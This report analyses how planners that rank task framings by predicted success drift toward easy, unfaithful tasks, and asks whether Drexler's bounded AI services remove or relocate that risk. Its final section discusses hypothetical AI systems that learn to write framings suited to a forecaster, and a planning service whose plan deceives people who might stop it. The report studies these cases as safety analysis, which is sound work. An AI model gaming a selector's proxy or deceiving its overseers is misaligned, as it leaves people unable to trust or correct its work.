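# Goodhart Pressure on Task Framing When Planners Choose Tasks by Predicted Success

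## What it means for a planner to choose its own task

Most work starts from an aim too loose to carry out or check, such as making a city's roads safer or educating a school's pupils. Before anyone can begin, somebody has to turn the aim into a precise task with a test of success, and a broad aim nearly always allows several such tasks. These tasks differ in how hard they are and in how easily anyone can tell whether the work succeeded. They also differ in how much of the aim they capture, and an easy task may capture very little.

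Economists, statisticians and AI researchers have long studied what goes wrong when people or machines optimize for a measure of success. The same problem can arise earlier, when someone chooses the task. This report examines the claim that a planner which ranks candidate tasks by predicted success will favour tractable, measurable tasks over those that serve the aim. This matters for AI because one well-known proposal for using very capable systems safely relies on giving them narrow, bounded tasks. If the claim is right, the bounds may only shift the risk of optimizing the wrong thing to the person or system that picks the tasks.

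### One aim, three tasks

Suppose a hospital wants its patients to fare better after discharge. That is the *aim*: what the person or body asking for the work wants, before anyone has made it precise. The hospital hands the aim to a *planner*, which may be a person, a department or an AI system, and which proposes precise versions of the aim, compares them and picks one. This planner comes back with three:

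- (A) fewer recorded readmissions to this hospital within 30 days;
- (B) fewer deaths and emergency visits anywhere within 90 days;
- (C) patients recovering at home as they would wish.

Each is a *framing*, a precise task with its own test of success, offered as a version of the aim. (C is a framing only in outline, since somebody would still have to decide what to ask the patients, and when.) The *solver* is whatever carries out the chosen task, such as a team of discharge nurses or software that schedules follow-up calls. *Predicted success* is the planner's estimate of how likely the solver is to succeed at a framing, or how well it will score on that framing's test. *Faithfulness* is how much of the aim the hospital would get if the solver fully succeeded at the task as framed, from 0 for none to 1 for all. It does not depend on the solver's skill, so better nurses would make success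 at A more likely without changing A's faithfulness.

A is the easiest of the three to score, because the hospital's own records contain the result a month after each discharge. B requires data from other hospitals and death registers, and two more months of waiting. C requires talking to people. But A counts a patient as a success even if they fall ill again and go to the hospital across town, or die at home.

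Researchers have ended up with something very like A. *Predicting 30-day readmission using DRG-based hospitalization data* used one hospital's records to forecast which patients would return, and counted only returns to that hospital because it could not link records across institutions. *Development and validation of dual-time-window readmission prediction models* noted that the usual quality indicator is unplanned readmission, but predicted readmission of any kind because its data could not distinguish planned returns from unplanned ones. Both papers were open about the substitution. Missing data forced them to make it, so neither case shows a planner ranking framings, but both show how readily researchers define a task by the data they have. The review *Is the Readmission Rate a Valid Quality Indicator?* describes patients whom a same-hospital count misses because they travel to a specialist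 centre for a complex operation, develop complications at home and are readmitted to their local hospital.

Official measures also have gaps. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, penalizes hospitals with high readmission rates, but its 30-day measure counts only formal inpatient admissions. Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, examined nine years of returns to a Milwaukee hospital network by patients with the conditions that Medicare targets. Of 11,633 returns within 30 days, 27% were emergency visits or observation stays (monitoring in a hospital without formal admission), all of which the measure excludes.

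A framing's value to the hospital depends on whether the solver succeeds and on how much of the hospital's aim that success achieves. A planner that ranks framings by predicted success considers only the first. If easy framings were on average as faithful as hard ones, the planner would sometimes pass over a better task but would have no tendency to choose worse ones. It is biased toward unfaithful framings only if easier framings tend to be less faithful, as in the hospital, where A is easy largely because of what it leaves out.

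### Where a planner sits in an AI system

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, has worked out in some detail how AI systems might plan work for other AI systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that very capable AI could consist of many separate services instead of one general agent with its own goals. Rohin Shah, in a summary of the work, defined a service as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Translating a document is a service, and so is building a new service. By building new services, a collection of narrow systems could come to cover nearly any job.

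Drexler's sketch of an AI system for engineering design shows most clearly the step at which somebody picks a framing. A conversational layer turns what the client says into an informal description. The next layer translates that description into a formal technical specification, refining the objectives with the client. After that, the core of the system generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification. In the hospital example, the conversational layer would take in the client's wish that patients do better at home, the specification layer would settle on A, B or C, and the core would search for the programme of phone calls and home visits that scores best. If the specification were A, the core would have no reason to consider C, however well it searched. The scoring takes the framing as given, although the client can still send the specification back,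 and in Drexler's sketch experience from use does inform later designs.

Drexler's later writing puts more weight on the choice among plans. In a 2023 essay on what he calls "open agencies", generative models produce a variety of proposals, most of which are discarded. A range of independent critics helps select among the rest, and task-bound agents with budgets and schedules carry out the selected proposals. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his retrospective on two years of essays, the proposing models compete with one another. People choose among the proposals, with advice from AI systems that point out problems and trade-offs, and can revise the ends as well as the means after assessing the results.

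This scheme does not require ranking plans by predicted success. Drexler suggested in 2019 that advisory systems offer sets of options with different mixes of cost, benefit and risk, and that clients judge them by Pareto criteria, which eliminate an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. For medical research, he wanted assessments of competing proposals to cover their costs and benefits to human beings as well as their technical merits. Ranking by predicted success is one way to fill in a part that Drexler left open. It is tempting because someone has to draw up a shortlist when there are many proposals and little human time to review them, and it is usually easier to forecast whether a plan will meet its own success criterion than to judge whether that criterion is worth meeting.

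### The streetlight and Goodhart's law

An old joke describes a similar mistake. A police officer finds a drunk man searching for his wallet under a streetlight. The man thinks he more likely dropped it across the street, but he is looking here because the light is better. *Joke* (O'Toole, 2013), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the story to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924, the earliest printing O'Toole knew of. In that version, a man who lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue looks for it in Copley Square because "the light's better up here". In an undated Persian tale, the folk character Nasreddin loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the yard. By the 1960s, the drunkard's search had become a stock warning in writing on scientific method. *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong* (Freedman, 2010) uses the name "streetlight effect" for researchers'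 habit of looking where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be.

Searching under the lamppost is sometimes reasonable. The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a short blog post, points out that it wastes time if the searcher knows the wallet is in the dark alley, but is a sensible way to start if they have no idea where it fell and are willing to try the alley later. 4gravitons' *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a post on a physics blog, adds that scientists build tools, and that the best place to build night-vision goggles is under a light. The hospital could defend choosing A on either ground. It might not know which framing matters most to its patients, or it might need the record-keeping that A requires before it could attempt B. Both defences depend on the hospital later trying other framings. The drunk in the joke may eventually look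 elsewhere because he finds no wallet, but a good score on A would give the hospital no reason to do so.

Goodhart's law is the more general idea that a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, tends to stop tracking its goal once people make choices to maximize it. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy in 1975, said that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens. The basketball and umbrella examples below come from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019).

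- Regressional: picking the highest scorers on an imperfect proxy also picks out whatever separates the proxy from the goal, so a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets a team that plays worse than its height suggested.
- Extremal: hard selection reaches extreme cases, where the relationship that held between proxy and goal in ordinary cases may no longer hold.
- Causal: someone intervenes to raise the proxy and the goal fails to follow, because the link between them did not run that way, as with carrying an umbrella to make it rain.
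- Adversarial: other agents with goals of their own exploit the proxy, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

People usually apply Goodhart's law to a solver optimizing for the test of a task that someone has already set. For a planner choosing among framings, the proxy is predicted success and the goal is to serve the aim. The regressional mechanism also applies directly here. A framing that drops the hard part of the aim is easier, which raises its predicted success without making it serve the aim better. A planner that picks the framing with the highest forecast is therefore selecting partly for that ease.

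The other three Goodhart mechanisms can also arise when a planner chooses its own task. A planner that compares thousands of machine-written framings, rather than five drafted by a committee, is more likely to find an odd one that last year's figures already satisfy (extremal). It might also change a framing to raise the forecast, perhaps by leaving out the frailest patients (causal). Or a department that knows how the planner ranks tasks might submit those it has nearly finished (adversarial). How much of this happens depends on *selection pressure*, meaning how strongly the choice favours high scorers, which grows with the number of candidates compared. Demski and Garrabrant expect the mechanisms to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial.

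### Three different failures

People who complain about badly chosen targets often confuse three problems that need different remedies. The simplest is solving a task badly. The hospital adopts A, the nurses make their calls, and readmissions don't change. The task's own test detects this failure, and a better solver would fix it.

Gaming a task's test is different, because the score improves while the thing it measures does not. Under A, staff could put returning patients under observation instead of admitting them. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, studied almost nine million Medicare hospitalizations from before and after the insurer announced its penalties. For heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, the readmission rate fell by 1.48 percentage points by the official count, but by only 0.66 when observation stays were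 included. Some of that gap may be gaming, but other Medicare payment rules were also pushing hospitals toward observation stays in those years, and the researchers stress that the measure misleads whether or not anyone set out to beat it. Hsuan, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department*, linked the penalty programme to 1.2% fewer readmissions from the emergency department among patients whose symptoms would usually call for admission. That association is consistent with pressure on the test, but it doesn't show what the doctors intended.

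A solver can also succeed at the wrong task. It does the task without cheating and the record is accurate, but the result doesn't serve the aim. Freedman describes how cardiologists in the early 1980s knew that heart-attack patients with steady heartbeats had the best odds of survival, so they gave patients drugs that suppressed irregular beats. The drugs did steady the heartbeat, but by the early 1990s cardiologists had realized that they were also killing heart-attack patients, about 56,000 a year by Freedman's figure. An audit of the heart monitors would have found nothing wrong, because the fault lay in the choice of task. Finding it required going back to the original aim, survival, and counting deaths.

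A planner that ranks framings by predicted success is especially prone to this last failure, because a good forecast of success does not prevent it. This raises two questions. The first is whether ranking by predicted success leads planners to choose less faithful tasks than they otherwise would, and by how much. The second is whether dividing AI work into bounded tasks removes the risk of optimizing the wrong thing or moves that risk to the choice of task.

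## What a simple model of selection predicts

Ranking tasks by predicted success can harm a planner's results a great deal or not at all, depending on how ease and faithfulness are correlated among the available tasks. Simple arithmetic shows when the harm is large. The probabilities and correlations in the examples are illustrative, so the direction of each result matters more than its size.

### Success times faithfulness

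Suppose that succeeding at a framing achieves a fraction of the hospital's aim equal to the framing's faithfulness, and that failing achieves nothing. The framing's expected value is then its chance of success multiplied by its faithfulness.

| Framing | Chance of success | Faithfulness | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fewer recorded readmissions here within 30 days | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| B: fewer deaths and emergency visits anywhere within 90 days | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
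| C: patients recovering at home as they would wish | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 |

A planner that ranks these tasks by success picks A, one that ranks by faithfulness picks C, and one that ranks by value picks B. The hospital's expected value is a quarter lower with A than with B, and about 40% lower with C than with B. Ranking by faithfulness alone does worse here than ranking by success alone, so tractability deserves some weight.

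How much weight the chance of success deserves depends on how widely the candidates differ. If their chances of success ran from 1% to 90% and their faithfulness only from 0.7 to 0.9, ranking by success would give nearly the right order. The right order also depends on how much a failed attempt achieves. A failed attempt at C might still help some patients, and if it delivered 0.2 of the aim, C's value would rise to 0.425 and exceed A's.

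Choosing the framing with the highest predicted success loses more value as solvers improve. Suppose that new software and more nurses raise the chances of success for A, B and C to 0.99, 0.95 and 0.85. Their values become roughly 0.40, 0.76 and 0.81. A still has the highest predicted success, but it is now worth less than half as much as C, which has become the best choice. When a solver succeeds at nearly every task, framings differ in value almost entirely because they differ in faithfulness.

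### Picking the likeliest of many

With hundreds of candidates, averages are easier to work with. Each framing's predicted success and faithfulness are measured in standard deviations above or below the pool average, and both are assumed to be normally distributed, with a correlation of *r* between them. A framing's faithfulness is then *r* times its predicted success, plus a remainder unrelated to predicted success. That remainder still averages zero when the planner picks the framing with the highest predicted success, so the expected faithfulness of the planner's choice is *r* times the expected value of the highest predicted success.

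The highest of several normal draws grows with their number, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page of statistical methods, sets out ways to compute it. Multiplying by *r* gives the faithfulness of the chosen framing, again in standard deviations from the pool's average:

| Framings compared | Expected highest forecast | Faithfulness if *r* = −0.4 | if *r* = −0.1 | if *r* = +0.4 |
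|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.62 | −0.15 | +0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −1.00 | −0.25 | +1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −1.30 | −0.32 | +1.30 |

With *r* at −0.4, the framing with the best forecast out of 1,000 is on average 1.30 standard deviations below the mean in faithfulness, which makes it less faithful than about 90% of the pool. The expected loss of faithfulness grows more and more slowly as candidates are added, since even ten billion draws would raise the expected maximum forecast to only about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. The tendency also has many exceptions. Out of ten framings, the one with the best forecast would still be more faithful than average about a quarter of the time.

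If *r* is zero, the planner gets average faithfulness no matter how many framings it compares. If *r* is positive, ranking by success makes the choice more faithful. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether *r* is negative, zero or positive in practice.

There is reason to expect a negative *r*, because a task often becomes easier, as with A, when someone leaves out the hard part of the aim or counts only early, nearby results. But a muddled framing can be both hard to carry out and far from the aim, and a nurse who knows the patients well may write a framing that is both practical and close to the aim. A pool with many framings of these two kinds would have a positive *r*.

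A shortlist can also produce a negative *r* where none existed. Suppose that success and faithfulness are unrelated across all possible proposals, and that a committee rejects every framing whose two scores add up to less than average. A framing that scores low on one must then score high on the other to survive, so the correlation among survivors is about −0.47. The average survivor is still 0.56 standard deviations more faithful than the average proposal, but a planner that then ranks the survivors by success alone loses some or all of that gain.

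Choosing a less faithful framing need not reduce value, because the chosen framing is also more likely to succeed. The log of a framing's value is the log of its chance of success plus the log of its faithfulness. Suppose these two logs are roughly normal, with equal variance and a correlation *r* of −0.4. Ranking framings by success then still improves value, by about 55% as much as ranking by value itself would. A negative *r* is enough to make the planner choose less faithful tasks than it otherwise would. But at −0.4, ranking by success does worse than picking a framing at random only if the standard deviation of log faithfulness is more than two and a half times that of log success.

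### The optimizer's curse

Noise in the forecasts causes a separate problem. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to rank first when its estimate happens to be too high.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The option with the highest estimate has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's, and a true value no higher. Its gap, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's gap. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's gap averages zero, so the gap for the option with the highest estimate averages zero or more.

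When several options are equally good, the expected disappointment is the expected value of the highest noise term. Smith and Winkler calculate that this is 0.85 standard deviations of the noise for three options and 1.54 for ten. If the hospital had three framings, each with a true 60% chance of success, and its forecast errors had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the highest forecast would average 68.5%.

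Disappointment shrinks when the options truly differ, because the planner then tends to choose the best one for its true value. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) shows that it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported: for three options spaced one standard deviation of noise apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. Errors that all the forecasts share also reduce it. If the planner overrates the nurses' skill by the same amount for every framing, all the forecasts are too high, but no framing gains an advantage.

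The optimizer's curse doesn't require any link between success and faithfulness. In the example with three equal framings, the result falls 8.5 points short of the hospital's forecast, but the hospital loses nothing by its choice because the other two framings were no better. A planner with perfect forecasts avoids the curse but will still pick A over B if it ranks by success. A hospital that checks only whether its forecasts come true will therefore detect the optimizer's curse but not the preference for A.

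The curse also has a fairly good remedy. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate toward the typical value for options of its kind, and pull noisier estimates further. They call this "disciplined skepticism". *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for Meta, where product experiments that looked good enough to launch often had inflated estimates of their effects. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, an online essay, describes a simpler check, which is to choose an option using one proxy and estimate its value using a second proxy with independent errors. The hospital could ask a forecaster who took no part in the ranking to assess the winner.

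Correcting the forecast doesn't always improve the choice. As Demski and Garrabrant observe, a Bayesian estimate contains no more information than the original score. If every forecast is equally noisy and the framings are of the same kind, the correction lowers the high forecasts but doesn't change their order. *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise finds that, when selecting among randomized experiments, the best correction depends on whether the decision-maker wants to estimate the winner's value accurately or to minimize regret over choosing it.

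Correcting forecasts for noise can change their order when some are noisier than others. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), which models common errors in organizations' decisions, finds that a cut-off on raw scores lets in too many candidates from the noisier group. The hospital's forecasts for C are probably noisier than its forecasts for A, because it has years of readmission records but has never tried to measure whether patients recover as they would wish. An uncorrected ranking might therefore sometimes pick C by luck. Suppose A's forecast is 1 standard deviation above the typical framing, with noise of 0.5 standard deviations, and C's is 2 above, with noise of 2. The Bayesian correction reduces the forecasts to 0.8 and 0.4, which puts A ahead. The new order is right as a forecast of success. But if unfamiliar, hard-to-measure tasks are often the more faithful ones, a planner that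 ranks by success alone will choose less faithful tasks after it corrects its forecasts than before.

### Filtering without a preference

Suppose the planner hands every framing to the solver without ranking them, and people look only at the tasks the solver completes. Unfaithful tasks can still dominate what they see.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 framings are misreadings of what the client asked for. The solver succeeds at 30% of the misreadings, which tend to be easier, and at 3% of the faithful framings, so it completes 60 misreadings and 24 faithful tasks. Someone checking the successes would find that 71% are misreadings, up from 20% of the framings before work began, even though nobody preferred easy tasks. A field trial on 700 open mathematics problems produced a real case of this kind.

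The share of successes that are misreadings depends on how common misreadings are and how much easier they are to solve. In the example, there are a quarter as many misreadings as faithful framings, and each is ten times as likely to be solved, so solved misreadings outnumber solved faithful tasks by 2.5 to 1. Even if more careful drafting reduced misreadings to one framing in twenty, they would still account for about a third of the successes. A stronger solver lowers the share only if it reduces the ratio between the two solve rates. If it solved 90% of misreadings and 30% of faithful tasks, 43% of its successes would be misreadings. If it doubled both of the original rates, the share would stay at 71%.

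Filtering can turn into preference if the planner learns from which past tasks got done. It will then forecast a much higher chance of success for tasks that resemble the misreadings, and if it ranks its next batch by that forecast, it will put those tasks first.

### The four Goodhart mechanisms in the choice of task

Suppose a city wants safer roads, and its planner ranks forty framings of the task by their predicted chance of success. The first is "put up warning signs at every school by June". Signs do some good, but this framing ranks first mainly because signs are easy to put up. The city will get less safety from it than its rank suggests. This is regressional Goodhart, the mechanism behind the correlation table. With a positive *r*, choosing from a longer list still brings more safety, but less than the forecasts suggest. With a negative *r*, a longer list tends to bring a less faithful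 task, though the city may still gain safety overall because that task is more likely to succeed. Demski and Garrabrant treat regressional Goodhart and the optimizer's curse as the same thing, which is reasonable when the proxy is a noisy estimate of the goal itself. The two differ here because the proxy estimates the chance of completing the task, not how much safety it will bring. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online critique, questions whether Goodhart's original law was about the regressional kind at all.

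Extremal Goodhart requires a longer list of framings. Among the city's forty framings, those with a 70% forecast may be better thought out than those with a 30% forecast, and an analyst might find a clear positive correlation between success and safety. The planner then has a language model write 10,000 more. Framings such as "no deaths on streets that are closed to traffic" now fill the top of the ranking, because they require no work and are certain to succeed. The correlation the analyst measured was real, but it held among ordinary framings and could not predict how safe these would be.

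*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of how far one can optimize a language model against a learned score, illustrates the causal kind with answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. A planner could make the same mistake with numerical targets. Suppose the city's past projects with numerical targets succeeded more often, and did more for safety, than those without. The planner adds a number to every framing, and its forecasts go up. But the earlier projects had numbers because the engineers in charge already understood the junctions they were working on, and adding a number to a framing doesn't give anyone that understanding.

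Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent that gains from being chosen. For example, a contractor might propose "cut the average speed on Mill Road by a fifth", knowing that roadworks due in spring will slow the traffic anyway. The forecast is accurate and the target is sensible, but the city pays for a reduction it would have had for nothing. Demski and Garrabrant argue that optimizers face this problem even without outside rivals, because a large enough search space is bound to include options that carry out adversarial strategies. An AI system trained with a reward each time the planner picked its proposal could learn to write framings that suit the planner's forecaster, whether or not its developers intended that.

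These mechanisms need different checks. Forecasting success more accurately would not have prevented the school signs, the closed streets or the contractor, because all three forecasts could have been right. A planner could also score each task's faithfulness and rank tasks by both faithfulness and predicted success, but the faithfulness score would also be a proxy.

### When a few errors are very large

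The correlation table assumes that *r* is the same throughout the ranking. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat a measure as the true goal plus an error, and work out how the goal changes as someone keeps only the options with higher and higher measures. In most of their cases the error is unrelated to the goal. The result depends on the error's *tail*, meaning how quickly the probability of very large errors falls. It falls very fast in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, a few errors are far larger than the rest, much like the largest fortunes in the distribution of wealth.

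With normal errors and a normally distributed goal, stricter selection keeps improving the goal, even though the correlation between measure and goal among the remaining options fades extremely slowly to zero. With exponential errors, which have a thicker tail, and a goal that has a maximum, the goal improves for a while and then levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart, where further selection neither helps nor harms. With power-law errors and the same bounded goal, the goal improves, then gets worse, and finally returns to the average for unselected options. This is strong Goodhart, where selecting too hard gives a worse result than stopping earlier.

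The harm arises because a poor option needs a larger error than a good one to clear a high bar. When errors follow a power law, an option that needs a larger error also tends to overshoot the bar by more. So among the options above the bar, the highest measures tend to belong to the worst options. If the goal also follows a power law, the measure is an excellent guide at the top when the goal has the thicker tail, but a harmful one when the error has a much thicker tail.

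El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when errors have thick tails. If the measure and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top half of the options may be counterproductive. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. This limit is sometimes much too strict. In one of their examples, where both the goal and the error follow power laws, the harm begins only around the top one in four million.

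They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift with what they see. The measure used to choose among versions of the system underestimated how easily those tastes shift, but it still had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Out of 100,000 versions, the one that ranked highest on the measure scored 986 on true satisfaction, while the best available scored 56,539. They acknowledge that this is a toy example, but it shows that a measure can correlate well with true satisfaction overall and still select a version far worse than the best.

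Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved similar results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which studies the training of language models on learned scores. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as selection gets stricter, the average true value ends up the same as it would be without selection. If the error has a light tail and the true value has no upper limit, stricter selection raises the average true value without limit. They also examined two such scoring models, one small and one medium-sized, and found score distributions consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but the researchers expect that the errors of future models could be heavy-tailed.

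Most of these theorems require the error to be independent of the goal, but in the choice of framing the error depends on the goal. If the hospital's forecasts are accurate, the error in using success as a proxy for value is the difference between success and value, which is 0.54 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.015 for C. The least faithful framing has the largest error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case of such dependence in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a thicker tail where the goal is worse. Strict enough selection then makes the goal worse without limit.

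In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) find that when the goal and the error are linked and both normal, selection keeps improving the goal, a case they call benign. This result assumes that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive correlation between measure and goal. That assumption fails for a pool of framings where likelier success goes with lower value, and the same formula then implies that the goal gets steadily worse. They also give a heavy-tailed example in which large errors go with low values of the goal, so raising the measure pushes the goal toward its minimum. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is thinner. In one version, doubling the required measure cuts the expected goal to about a quarter, while with a thinner tail the same change cuts it to about an eighth. The link between error and goal can therefore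 matter as much as the size of the largest errors.

A planner that ranks framings by probability of success has some protection because a probability can't exceed 1. Neither the forecast nor its distance from the framing's value can have a heavy tail in the strict sense, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophe they describe. Expected citations and revenue have no such limit. Bounding the score doesn't solve the extremal problem, however. If thousands of framings have forecasts close to 1, the planner can't use predicted success to choose among them, so it typically ends up with an ordinary near-certain task. In the city's case, many of those tasks would be about closed streets.

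The normal model is therefore a reasonable guide for a committee comparing a few dozen framings, but not for a machine that generates thousands. One response is to select less hard. Demski and Garrabrant describe *quantilization*, in which the planner draws at random from the top fraction of a pool it trusts instead of taking the best option. If forecasts in the pool overstate value by at most 0.02 on average, a random draw from the top tenth overstates it by at most 0.2 on average, even if all the overstatement is in that tenth. The method requires grounds for trusting the pool, and it reduces the effect of a negative *r* without removing it. With *r* at −0.4, a random draw from the top tenth of a large pool is on average 0.70 standard deviations less faithful than the mean, compared with 1.30 for the framing with the best forecast out of 1,000.

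## Whether bounded tasks remove the risk or move it

A bounded task limits what an AI system may do. Drexler describes limits on a task's purpose, scope of action, resources and side effects, and gives the example of software that drives particular cars, usually on particular streets. Such limits address the old worry that a very capable AI with an open-ended goal would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, whatever the goal was. A system that has to finish one job on time and within budget has much less reason to do either. People disagree about whether the limits also protect against optimizing the wrong thing. The limits might reduce that risk, move it to whoever chooses the tasks, or increase it.

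### What the limits leave out

The limits on a task constrain the solver only after the planner has chosen the task. Suppose the hospital's discharge software may only schedule phone calls, within a fixed budget, for 30 days after each patient goes home. Those limits keep the software from doing anything alarming while it pursues A, the count of recorded readmissions. The hospital could set equally tight limits for B, the count of deaths and emergency visits anywhere, so the limits give the hospital no reason to prefer B to A.

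In an online exchange under Shah's summary of Drexler, Wei Dai, a longtime participant in debates about AI safety, imagined asking a planning service for a plan to cure cancer. The service would be bounded, since it only had to produce a plan, but Dai saw nothing to stop the plan from causing human extinction or deceiving anyone who might prevent it. A person could read the plan and reject it, but Dai was imagining someone in a hurry who had removed that step. Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would now belong to the plan and not to the service, "one level up". He thought they would be easier to find and fix there, though he couldn't really say why. Peter McCluskey, another commenter, thought that Drexler would consider "cure cancer" too broad a goal to give to software and would want people to break it into narrower tasks. The scheme therefore requires, as McCluskey put it, "some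 not-yet-common sense about what goals to give the software". But breaking up a goal means choosing framings, so much of the scheme's safety would still depend on whoever chooses them.

Checks within a task can't show whether it was the right task. Two hospitals could have identical records, though one wants only to avoid readmission penalties and the other wants its patients to recover. If both adopt task A and succeed, any check that uses only the task, its limits and its recorded results must come out the same for both, although only one hospital got what it wanted.

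People and systems working on a task may still notice things that its test doesn't count. A nurse who phones patients under A will hear that some of them ended up in the hospital across town, and an AI solver with broad medical knowledge might point out the same gap. Drexler argues that a system can have broad knowledge and still stick to a narrow task, as translation software does. But he also expects selection for efficiency to eliminate off-task activity, because it takes time and money. That pressure helps keep a solver within its limits, but it would also discourage the solver from questioning the task, unless the hospital counted that as part of the job.

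An error in the framing carries over into everything that people build on it, and delegation can make the loss grow. Suppose a goal passes through five levels of planners, each dividing up what it receives and preserving 90% of what mattered in it. If the losses multiply, the tasks at the bottom serve 59% of the original aim. In Drexler's sketch of a design system, finished designs also go into a shared library for later projects, so another hospital could reuse a programme that scored well on A. A single agent with A as its goal would have the same error, though, and might give people fewer chances to notice it.

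The record of successes can also influence the next choice of task. Suppose narrow framings succeed 90% of the time and faithful ones 30%, and a planner starts with equal numbers of each. Every year it divides its work in proportion to the previous year's successes. Narrow framings make up 75% of the work in the second year, 90% in the third and 96% in the fourth, without anyone changing their mind about the aim. The extent of this drift depends on what the record contains. Drexler expects widely used services to learn from people's criticism and advice as well as from successes and failures, so patients' complaints about A could slow or reverse the drift, provided the planner received them before it drew up the next plan and gave them some weight.

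These arguments show that limits on the solver can't correct a bad choice of task, but not that choosing among tasks is as dangerous as the search that the limits restrain.

### One of ten, or one of a million

A planner usually compares far fewer options than a solver does. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* measures selection in *bits*, as the base-two logarithm of one over the probability that a random pick would be at least as good as the option chosen. Choosing the best of ten framings is 3.3 bits of selection, while a one-in-a-million solution is 19.9 bits, according to a later essay, *How to measure optimisation power*. If a committee picks one of ten framings and software then picks one of a million call schedules, the committee has supplied only about a seventh of the total selection. Since Goodhart effects grow with selection pressure, the committee's choice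 might seem safer than the software's.

But bits measure how selective a choice is, not how much harm it does. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an essay comparing several definitions, notes that Yudkowsky's uses only the order in which someone ranks the options. Picking the second best of eight is 2 bits whether the eight are almost equally good or half of them would be ruinous. The number of bits also doesn't depend on whether the ranking has anything to do with the aim. Choosing the best of a million schedules by an accurate measure of patients' recovery would be about 20 bits and do only good, while choosing the easiest of ten framings, which is far fewer bits, could lose half of what the hospital wanted.

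Even when the ranking is equally bad in both cases, harm grows more slowly than the number of bits of selection. In the normal model with a correlation of −0.4, the most promising framing of ten is 0.62 standard deviations below average in faithfulness, and the most promising of a million is about 1.9 below, so six times as many bits cause about three times the loss. The planner's choice, though it uses few bits, also sets the goal for the solver's much larger search, so adding the two bit counts together hides the most important difference between them.

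The planner's selection is also easy to undercount, because the ten framings may themselves have been chosen from a larger set. *How to measure optimisation power* raises a similar question about what the definition means by a million random tries. In Drexler's open agencies, planning models produce many proposals and discard most of them. If a model drafted 10,000 framings, software passed on the ten with the best forecasts, and a committee then picked the best of those, the total selection would be 13.3 bits. Repeated revision can have the same effect. Six rounds, each keeping the best of ten variants of the previous winner, could supply as much selection as one choice from a million.

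The better argument for the planner's side is that people can read framings. A framing may be a sentence or a page long, whereas nobody could read the million schedules that a solver considers. Plans in an open agency must be in a form that other components can act on, and Drexler regards poorly explained ones as good candidates for rejection. People can also reject a framing before anyone has phoned a patient, which wastes only a little drafting. Even a mediocre reviewer could help a lot. Suppose seven of ten shortlisted framings are unsound because they leave out something essential, and the reviewer catches 80% of those while wrongly rejecting 10% of the sound ones. Unsound framings then fall from 70% of the list to 34%.

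Readability has its limits, because a reviewer can understand a framing and still miss what it omits. "Fewer recorded readmissions to this hospital within 30 days" is clear, but it leaves out readmissions to the hospital across town, and the reviewer has to know enough to think of them. C, patients recovering at home as they would wish, looks badly explained by comparison, since nobody has settled what to ask the patients or when. A rule against poorly explained plans would reject C first. Reviewers are also less reliable when someone has tuned the proposals to please them. Demski and Garrabrant argue that people couldn't be trusted to foresee the problems in proposals that an optimizer had shaped to look good to them, and that neither could an AI system whose values perfectly matched a person's.

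Reviewing the planner's proposals before work starts reduces the risk, at least when the reviewers know the subject and the planner hasn't learned what gets past them. The size of the reduction depends on how the planner generates and filters its proposals, and limits on the solver's task don't control that process.

### Drexler's safeguards for the choice of task

Drexler's 2019 report lists task selection among the stages of developing an AI system, along with design, testing, feedback from use and upgrades. He considers it part of the developers' job to make human guidance easy at these stages.

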